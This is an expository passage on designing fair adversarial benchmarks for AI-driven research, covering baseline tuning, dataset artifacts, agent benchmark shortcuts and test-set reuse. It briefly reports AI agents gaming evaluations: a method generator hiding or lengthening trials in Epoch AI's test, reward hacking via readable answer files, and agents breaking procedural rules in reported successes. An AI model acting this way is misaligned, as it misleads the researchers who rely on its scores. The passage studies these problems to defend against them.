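The simplest baseline is often a well-written prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a language model, which here means making it bring a given concept into its answers. One way uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each supposed to represent one concept. Researchers strengthen a feature and see whether the concept appears. On a scale from 0 to 2, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 on average, and asking the model to mention the concept scored 0.894.

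Sparse autoencoders also seemed to have an advantage in probing, where a small classifier extracts information from a model's internal activity. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that this advantage shrank when researchers let the ordinary classifiers combine information from a whole passage too.

Claims about faster code depend even more on the starting point. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes a small agent-tuned GPU program that ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable version. It also cites a speed-up Sakana AI announced, which fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times under a fair comparison, with no change to the code.

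Agents that search through many recipes have a particular reason to reuse stored baseline scores, since retraining the old model for every comparison takes a lot of compute. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) took baseline scores for 19 image-recognition tasks from a public collection, then retrained those baselines to check them. After retraining, an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9. The stored scores were on average 12.8 points too low for the four tasks that the paper's search had selected, but slightly too high for the 13 it had not selected. A search for large gains tends to select tasks whose stored baselines are too low. Overall, each extra point of gain over a stored score corresponded to only about a fifth of a point of gain over a retrained one.

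### The expected best score after *n* trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues gave a formula in *Show Your Work* (2019) for how much of a score comes from tuning alone. Suppose that a tuner picks settings at random and that V is the score from one trial. The expected best score after n trials is

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over all possible scores v. The first term in the brackets is the probability that every trial scores v or less, and the second is the probability that every trial scores less than v. The difference is therefore the probability that the best score is exactly v.

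The invented training recipe shows how uneven tuning can affect a claim. The agent reported 200 false answers with the new recipe and 250 with the old one. Suppose it tried 20 settings for the new recipe and only one for the old. Suppose too that a randomly chosen setting of the old recipe gives 270 false answers six times in ten, 230 three times in ten and 190 once in ten, for an average of 250.

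Fewer false answers are better, so the inequalities are reversed. The best of n trials is 270 only if every trial gives 270, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. It is 230 with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ, and 190 otherwise. The formula simplifies to 190 + 40 × 0.9ⁿ + 40 × 0.6ⁿ, which gives 250 false answers for one trial, 217 for five, 204 for ten and 195 for twenty. If the old recipe also gets 20 trials, it should do slightly better than the new one, which eliminates the claimed 20% cut.

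There is still a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 trials miss the good setting. The old recipe would then appear to give 230 false answers, and part of the false gain would remain.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so a tester runs perhaps 50 trials and uses the observed shares. The resulting estimate tends to fall somewhat below the true expected best, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out. Underestimating a baseline helps the method generator. Agents also learn from each result instead of choosing settings at random, so a capable agent tuning the old recipe should do better than the formula predicts.

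### Who tunes the baseline, and with what budget

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and compute as the proposed method, and recommends that researchers state the tuning budget. When the method-proposing and benchmark-building AIs are adversaries, the benchmark builder should tune the baselines, because it gains if the method's advantage disappears.

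The simplest equal-budget rule is to match the number of trials, but a method generator could cheat by making each trial longer, or by leaving some out of its report, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Epoch AI's test. The count should therefore come from the computing service's records and cover chip-hours as well as trials. It should also include the ideas the generator tried and dropped, since choosing among them was part of the search.

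Zhong and colleagues ran a similar check. Ten of the 20 published baselines in their scientific suite had been tuned in the original papers, seven of them by a systematic search, and the other ten used fixed settings. To test whether tuning explained the agents' gains, they reran the same agent with the same eight chips and twelve hours, but let it change only the hyperparameters. It performed well below the unrestricted agent on every benchmark in the comparison. This is good evidence that most of the gain came from changes to the methods, although it doesn't show that the changes were new.

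Matching the full budget of a large search would take a great deal of compute and may not be necessary. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gave algorithms for controlling simulated robots 200 tuning trials each, and most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so 50 trials might be enough to expose a large false gain but not to decide between two nearly equal methods.

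Both sides need to agree on what counts as the old method before tuning starts. The easiest choice is whatever the generator began with, as in AIChilles, a system that uses the original program as its baseline. The builder then tunes the old method on development data, fixes its settings, and trains both methods again with new seeds. Retraining matters because part of the winning score in any search comes from luck. Both methods should also run on the same machine. In *AutoTuneBench*, one change made a program 17.4% faster on one computer but only 0.5% faster on another computer of the same model. The final comparison uses the held-out test, which is run only once.

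The two sides also have to settle in advance when a claim counts as overturned. Suppose each recipe gets ten fresh runs, and the number of false answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 14. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the recipes' averages is then about 13. If the new recipe averages eight fewer false answers than the tuned old one, the true difference is probably between 5 more and 21 fewer. The claim of 50 fewer has failed, but a small gain is still possible, so the builder shouldn't be allowed to report that the method is useless. With only three runs each, the margin would be about 32, too wide to distinguish a gain of 25 from none.

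### Can a builder sink a sound method?

A builder that is rewarded when methods fail might keep tuning the old recipe until it beats a better method. In the invented case, the old recipe should give 195 false answers after 20 tuning trials and would give 190 after 500. A new recipe that gave 192 after 20 trials would beat the old one at equal effort but lose to the 500-trial version. That loss matters if the generator claimed to beat the best available result, but not if it claimed to do better for the same effort.

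Some methods are valuable because they need little tuning, and a single comparison at a large budget would hide this. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for a range of tuning budgets. On one simulated navigation task, the new method is expected to succeed 65% of the time after a single trial, while three competing methods tuned for the task reached 53%, 42% and 39%. A builder would have trouble overturning this result by tuning the competing methods a little more.

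A builder could also add the new idea to the old method and call the result a baseline. For example, if the new method differs from the old one only in how it orders the training data, and the builder's tuner is allowed to change that order, the baseline will soon match the new method. Fixing the range of allowed settings in advance prevents this.

I think bad handling of the new method is a bigger risk than over-tuning the old one.

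The evaluator has little reason to run a rival's method well, and *AXBENCH* may be an example. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that its test understated what sparse autoencoders can do. They matched features to the topic tags people put on online forum posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then scored close to LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, though prompting remained ahead.

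Their rebuttal also has a baseline problem. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, possibly because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too if they had rerun it. But the original result clearly depended on feature selection, so the method generator should make such choices and freeze them with the method. If the benchmark builder moves the test to a different model, the generator should get as many trials on that model as the baseline does.

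Even honest evaluators can disagree. While Wen and colleagues were re-testing optimizers at Stanford, Semenov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study. The optimizer Mars did better than Muon in Semenov's tests but worse in the Stanford ones. The Stanford team attributes most of the difference to batch size. A builder could favor the old method by picking the batch size that suits it, so the conditions stated with a claim should also include batch size.

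### The same agent without its results

Another baseline for automated research is the agent itself without any experimental results. An agent may run 87 experiments and report a good score that it could have reached from what it already knew. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with its Discovery Certification Protocol.

The protocol first checks on hidden data that the result beats an ordinary baseline. Then fresh agents try to reach the same score with the same model, budget, starting information and web pages, but they get no measurements back. They may use any method. If one of them succeeds, the claim fails. If all n fail, the protocol puts an upper limit on the chance that another such agent would succeed:

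p = 1 − α^(1/n)

α is the accepted risk of error. If the true chance of success were p, all n attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that equal to α gives the formula. With 96 failures and α = 0.01, the limit is 4.7%.

In an optional last step, pairs of agents start from the same point. One agent in each pair gets the true results of its experiments, and the other gets neutral messages with no measurements.

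On a packing problem, the research agent improved the score from 0.9140 to 0.9349, but its experiments had not been necessary, because an agent without feedback found two solutions that scored 0.9363 and 0.9356. On a database speedup task, none of 96 agents without feedback matched the research agent. When pairs of agents started from the same point, all 30 given truthful feedback reached the research agent's score, and none of the 30 given neutral messages did.

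The results on real data are harder to interpret. In one task, the research agent had to fill in a table predicting how well 16 versions of a data-processing program would estimate the drag on yachts. It scored 0.7677, but it had already measured eight of the 16 entries, and the evaluator copied those straight into the table. None of 96 agents without measurements came close enough to count as matching it, which is unsurprising because they were missing half the answer. The gain is also much smaller against the best of those agents, which scored 0.4641, than against the ordinary baseline, which scored 0. Luck probably contributed as well, since only 9 of 30 fresh agents with truthful feedback reached the original score.

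Ning and colleagues spent $61 on the database audit because each attempt was short. Repeating Anthropic's $18,000 weak-to-strong search 96 times would cost about $1.7 million. But a benchmark builder trying to overturn a claim can stop at the first agent that succeeds without feedback, which may take only a few attempts.

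## Building tests that expose shortcuts

A benchmark builder can tune the baseline perfectly and still approve a false claim, because a new method can beat the baseline by exploiting a dataset artifact that reveals the answers. Detecting these artifacts requires a different kind of test, and researchers developed most of the techniques between 2018 and 2021 on a single language task.

### Guessing from half the question

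In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (*entailment*), definitely false (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick as the neutral one, and a sentence about the pets sitting on a couch as the contradiction.

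People who write many hypotheses for inference datasets develop habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that entailed hypotheses often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Contradictions often contained "nobody" or "no", or described people sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Contradictions also mentioned cats unusually often, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For neutral hypotheses, workers tended to add a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. The example in the workers' instructions may have started some of these habits, since it includes "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

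Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

To see how much this had inflated published results, they divided the SNLI test into questions the hypothesis-only classifier got right and questions it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The overall score therefore overstated what the system could do. But the system had also learned something about inference, because 72.7% is far above guessing on questions where the usual clues point to the wrong answer.

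### Input ablation

This experiment is an example of *input ablation*, the easiest way to look for artifacts. The tester picks the part of each question that a system should need to answer it, deletes that part from both the training and the test questions, and trains a system on what is left. If that system does clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, the remaining text contains clues to the answers.

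In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only system on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which saw both sentences, had scored 80.6%. The relative gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written from scratch.

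A low score after ablation is weaker evidence. On one of the four datasets that seemed clean, even the best published system given both sentences did no better than guessing, so nobody had shown that a system could learn the task. The method also misses any shortcut that uses both halves of the question.

### A test that makes one shortcut fail

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems might take such a shortcut by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", the rule works for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but fails for "The judge paid the actor". Training on MultiNLI would favor the rule, because 2,158 of its training examples fit it and only 261 contradict it.

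HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, written from templates, that covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. Four systems that did well on MultiNLI were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, where guessing would score 50%, they mostly scored below 10%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

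A test like this could also be unfairly hard, so McCoy and colleagues gave some of the pairs to people. Language experts scored 97% and online workers 76%. The workers made about as many mistakes on one half as on the other, which suggests that they weren't using the shortcut.

When the researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, most of the systems did very well on HANS. The researchers then left some sentence types out of the added data to test whether the systems would generalize to them, and they did so only partly. BERT scored 0% on entailed pairs with a passive premise when every passive premise in the added data was paired with a hypothesis it did not entail. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

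When method-proposing AIs receive used tests for development, a high score on more questions of the same type may only mean that the method has learned that type. Benchmark builders should therefore hold back whole types of question as well as individual questions.

HANS worked because McCoy and colleagues guessed the shortcut correctly, which nobody managed with the answer-counting trick that Anthropic's agents found.

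### Adversarial filtering

*Adversarial filtering* removes patterns that nobody has named. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used it to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. For most questions, the right answer came from the video's next caption. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question, and the filter chose among them by repeating four steps:

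1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, train a group of simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones by their style, such as their length and choice of common words.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with ones that fool them.
4. Make a new random split and start again, until the classifiers do little better than chance.

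Online workers then removed generated endings that were gibberish or too plausible. On the finished questions, five people voting together scored 88%, and the best system scored 59.2%.

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed the opening of each scene, and BERT still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the previous year's best system had scored on intact questions. The original SWAG study had also tested systems on the endings alone, and its best system reached only about 43%. The artifact was already in the dataset, but the systems of 2018 were too weak to exploit it.

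The problem was mostly the language model that wrote the wrong endings. Its writing was so unlike a person's that even when BERT was the filter, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. When a newer model, GPT, wrote the endings, accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers therefore built HellaSwag, a new set of 70,000 questions, with GPT as the writer and BERT as the filter. People scored 95.6% on it, and the largest BERT model scored 47.3%.

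HellaSwag later proved to have shortcuts too. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the question text or replaced it with filler Latin, and about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. One model with 32 billion parameters scored about 84% with the question and 62% without it, where guessing would give 25%. An AI annotator, whose judgments mostly agreed with those of people on a sample, found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the questions. One such ending suggests improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". GPT wrote the wrong endings, which fooled BERT in 2019, but current models can often pick the right ending simply because it is the only well-written one.

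Filtering can also create artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves that word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a new clue. A benchmark builder that filters its questions would have to rerun the ablation afterwards, with the strongest model it can get.

### Writing questions against a live model

People can also write new questions while a model answers them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of this. A worker received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and the model answered immediately. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. After each round, the researchers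 trained a stronger model with the new questions and chose new passages for the next.

The models became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of attempts in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. The questions were still hard. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data scored 92.6% on SNLI but 48.9% and 44.4% on the tests from the last two rounds, where guessing gives 33%.

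Checking the labels made a large difference. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, and the checkers confirmed fewer than two-thirds of those as errors. In the later rounds they confirmed only about half. An AI benchmark builder rewarded for every apparent failure, with labels no better than these workers', might earn half of its reward from questions whose answers nobody else would confirm.

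Adversarial NLI also had new artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on the older datasets did no better than chance on it, so the writers had avoided the old ones. But when trained on the new questions as well, such a model scored between 42.8% and 49.7%. In the last two rounds, that was nearly as good as a model that saw the whole question. Nie and colleagues reasonably take this small gap as a sign of how difficult the questions are, but it also means that a few points of progress on this test could come from the hypotheses alone.

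*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applied the ablation to hypotheses written by language models and found artifacts there too. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on those written by people, so different models may produce similar artifacts.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website with four tasks. Between 33% and 44% of submitted examples were confirmed model errors. The most convincing result came from hate-speech detection, where trained analysts wrote examples to fool a model over four rounds and the researchers retrained it after each one. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the training helped beyond the analysts' own examples.

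*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds.

### What does a collection of failures measure?

Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made entirely of those mistakes. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that questions selected to defeat one model may therefore not measure the intended ability. Selection removes questions that test skills the targeted model has mastered, including skills that other models may lack. It also favors models that differ from the targeted one, because a new model can top the leaderboard by making just as many mistakes on different questions.

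The invented training recipe shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the old recipe gives false answers to 250 questions and the new one to 200, with 120 questions in common. If the benchmark builder keeps only the 200 questions that the new recipe gets wrong, the new recipe scores zero and the old one gets 80 right, so the better recipe looks much worse.

In the second round of Adversarial NLI, workers wrote questions meant to fool RoBERTa, which then scored 19.3% on that round's test. A BERT model with similar training scored 32.6%, although BERT was slightly weaker than RoBERTa on SNLI.

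In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets against each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filters made the questions harder for nearly every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, which usually hurt the targeted model most. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, since the filtered scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose labels people disagreed about.

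Wrong labels become a bigger problem as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on several saturated benchmarks, including the school maths set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than the share that leading models got wrong. Anyone who collects a strong model's failures on such a benchmark may end up with mostly faulty questions.

HellaSwag provides some evidence against Bowman and Dahl's view, because BERT came first among the models tested even though the filter targeted it. Kiela and colleagues accept that targeting one model can distort a test and suggest targeting several different models at once. They would also keep the questions from earlier rounds and add ordinary ones, though they admit none of this guarantees a fair test of future models.

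*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, uses different models to select questions than the ones it compares. To limit bad labels, it first required a Wikipedia page supporting each answer. It then kept only the questions that five freely downloadable models all got wrong, and used them to evaluate companies' proprietary models. Using separate models removes the direct bias against any model in the comparison, although a proprietary model that resembles one of the five could still be at a disadvantage.

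Bowman and Dahl would accept adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. They would run these occasionally, alongside regular evaluations on an ordinary benchmark. An adversarial split could make the same comparison by having the benchmark builder attack both recipes with equal effort. If 1,000 attempts against each recipe produced 250 confirmed failures of the old one and 200 of the new one, the results would support the claimed 20% cut.

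### Defences against adversarial images

The closest human precedent for the adversarial split comes from image recognition. About a decade before Nicholas Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, researchers discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier give almost any answer. In Carlini's example, a classifier labels a picture "tabby cat" with 88% confidence, then labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence after a change that people can't see. Many researchers proposed defences and published tests of them. Others, including Carlini, built new tests for particular defences and showed in many papers that those defences didn't work.

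In the talk, Carlini broke a defence that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. When its authors attacked it with their own test, accuracy rose to 100% on the sample used, although an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The published defence was a fixed method, and its authors had little incentive to keep testing it once it seemed to work. The person who broke it had an incentive to find flaws and needed very little time. This is good evidence for separating the roles of proposing and testing methods, although it is only one case, which Carlini chose to demonstrate.

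The best defences are a fairer measure of progress. Carlini showed their accuracy on a standard image dataset under a common set of attacks released in 2020. The best accuracy had risen fairly steadily until then, but it levelled off over the next four years, despite a total of more than 9,000 papers on the subject. Opponents can expose false claims, but they can't guarantee that anyone will find a method that works.

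Carlini warned alignment researchers that defences for language models are harder to check than defences for image classifiers. With images, everybody agrees on the right label, and a computer can search for failures automatically. Carlini could judge a new image defence in about two days, but thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. Even defining success precisely is difficult for a goal such as never explaining how to build a bomb. Text offers far fewer possible inputs than images, so defences for language models might be easier to build, but Carlini's main worry was that nobody could tell whether they worked.

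Carlini advised choosing a problem that doesn't also require solving adversarial examples. When some AIs propose methods and others build benchmarks to challenge them, this is a strong reason to hold the builders to the conditions stated with each claim. A builder that may use any input will probably defeat every method, so its results won't separate true claims from false ones. If the claim is about ordinary factual questions in English, the builder has far fewer inputs to choose from.

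### Shortcuts in current agent benchmarks

Agents can take shortcuts that a text classifier can't, because they can search the web, read files and run code. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They looked for openings, such as a published solution or a readable answer file, then worked out how the agent used them and whether the score was misleading. They found evidence of such openings and of reward hacking in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in another. In paired comparisons, scores were 0.45 to 1.00 higher with the shortcut than without it. If scores run from 0 to 1, a gap of 1.00 means the entire score came from the shortcut.

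An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents had broken procedural rules in 27% to 78% of their reported successes. A test that checks only the final state would count all of these as passes.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) takes the approach of HANS and plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, so the testers know in advance what to look for. The researchers told some agents that a higher score didn't count if it came from a leak or a quirk of the benchmark. Adding a step in which the agent had to label each of its experiments valid, invalid or unsure, with a reason, made almost no difference.

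*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) uses a modern version of input ablation to audit tests of guards, which are programs that approve or block an agent's actions. The audit first checks whether a deliberately crude rule can predict the right decisions from details such as tool names or the length of the record. It then tests directly whether those details affect guards' decisions.

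The second step is needed because a detail that predicts the answer isn't always an artifact. A good guard, for example, should take into account a label marking some text as untrusted. A benchmark builder that treated every predictive detail as a flaw would reject sound methods. Instead, it should change the suspicious detail without changing the right answer, then check whether the method's answer changes.

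## Replacing benchmarks that are used up

Even a benchmark with no shortcuts is useful only for a limited time. It may saturate, or agents may try so many methods on the same questions that the top method wins partly by luck, even if its score is far from the ceiling. Harder questions solve saturation, but reducing the effect of luck requires fresh questions or telling the agents less about their scores.

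### How fast scores reach the ceiling

Some recent benchmarks have gone from nearly impossible to mostly solved in less than two years. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, although the model had access to tools.

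The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% about a year later. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so the benchmark still separates the leading models easily.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. They rated saturation as high if the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors, which was true of 29 benchmarks. Saturation was modestly more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those over five years old compared with 43% of those under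 two.

The "nearly half" figure is uncertain, though, because it depends on how the index counts questions. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions, so a 10,000-question test counts as if it had 100. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 86%. The ordinary standard error of that gap is about half a point, so the difference is clearly real. The index instead uses 4.6 points and rates the benchmark as moderately saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category on the five-category scale, although their order changed little.

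In a 2026 podcast on whether AI benchmarks are doomed, Epoch AI's host suggested that most now saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, was more optimistic. His example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that took about two years to saturate. It was expensive to make because experts had to test one another's questions. Burnham also argued that a benchmark is useful even if models solve it on release day, because people then know what the models can do. But a benchmark builder can't use a test to compare an old recipe with a new one if both pass it.

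Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, prefers tasks that can be made harder almost without limit. In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and experiment with a working copy. The programs can range from a few lines of code to millions, and bigger ones are harder to rebuild. Even so, AI had solved many of the early tasks before MirrorCode came out.

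### How much luck can add

Luck can produce a large apparent gain long before a benchmark saturates. In the invented training recipe example, suppose the test has only 200 factual questions and the old recipe gives 50 false answers. An agent tries 150 changes to the recipe, about as many methods as Anthropic's agents tried for each failure in August 2026, and none makes any real difference. The number of false answers will still vary from method to method, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the best of the 150 will typically give about 34. The agent could then report a cut of 32%, well above the 20% in the original claim. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best of 150 such changes would typically show a cut of about 14%.

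This calculation assumes that the methods make their mistakes independently. Variants of one recipe usually get many of the same questions wrong, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores.

There is a standard limit on how far any of the scores can be from the truth. If someone fixes k methods before seeing any scores, and the test has n questions, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

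2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 200 questions, ε is 9.6 percentage points for one method, 14.7 for 150 methods and 18.0 for 10,000. The error grows only with the square root of log(k)/n, so trying many more methods adds little to it, as long as nobody uses the scores to decide what to try next.

### When agents learn from the scores

Hill-climbing breaks that condition, because each new method depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad this can get with a simple attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and makes a final list from the majority answer to each question among the kept lists. The kept lists each agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

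With 200 questions and 150 random lists, the final list would score about 68% and the best single list about 59%. With 3,000 random lists, those scores would rise to about 98% and 62%. On new questions, the final list would still be right only half the time.

The error from this attack grows with the square root of k/n, so the number of submissions, k, is no longer inside a logarithm. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can produce only k methods, but one that reacts to its scores could produce a different method after every possible series of scores, and the error limit has to cover all of them. Even if each reply were just "better" or "worse", 150 replies would allow 2¹⁵⁰ possible histories. Replacing k with that number in the formula gives an error limit of 52 points on a 200-question test, which is too high to guarantee anything.

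Benchmarks last longer when their questions have more possible answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that the number of submissions needed to raise a score by a given amount without any real improvement grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark that requires sorting 50,000 photographs into 1,000 categories. Their best attack raised the score by about 3% after 5,000 submissions. A benchmark builder should therefore get more use out of a test that asks for a name or a number than one that asks for yes or no.

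### The Ladder and other ways to report less

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* limits what participants learn. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the best method so far gives 24% false answers. If the next method gives 22%, the Ladder reports 24% again. If a later method gives 20%, it reports 21%.

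An agent therefore learns nothing from small random differences between methods. There can also be at most eight improvements between 24% and zero, which keeps the number of possible histories fairly small. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so the number of submissions again affects it only through a logarithm.

Blum and Hardt simulated their random-list attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The attack greatly inflated the score under the ordinary rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, but had little effect under the Ladder. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting, so this result is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it reduces overfitting.

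The Ladder doesn't make small tests reliable. For 200 questions and 150 submissions, its guarantee allows an error of more than 50 points, whatever margin is used. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. Another problem is that a team can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A group of agents that share their findings, like the nine in Anthropic's April experiment, should therefore count as one participant.

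Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tell the agent even less. Their system, REUSE, reports only whether it has accepted a change. It also counts every possible history of acceptances and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. They tested it in 30 searches of 200 rounds each, with a language model proposing up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest land. They checked every accepted change on 50,000 fresh examples.

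With a reused test of 2,000 examples, 20.7% of the changes that the worst ordinary selection rule accepted were useless or harmful, while REUSE accepted no such changes. Taking the best of the eight proposals in each round improved the final program by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE, so most of the bad changes must have done little harm. Someone who only wants a better program could ignore them. But if each accepted change became a published claim, as it would in automated research, about one claim in five would be false.

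A simpler rule, which divided the allowed error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also accepted no false changes, but it was so strict that the program improved by only 2.35 points. With 10,000 test examples, the program improved by 6.90 points under the same rule, so a larger test removed most of the advantage of the more sophisticated rule.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

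By 2019, researchers had been comparing methods on the same few image benchmarks for almost ten years. If the worst case were typical, much of their progress would have been false. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could.

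Every model did worse on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Later models dropped less than earlier ones, and each point of progress on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If overfitting had caused the drops, the later models should have dropped further, because researchers had tuned them after seeing many more scores. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the pictures they had collected.

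Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison, because Kaggle splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point, even for the best submissions.

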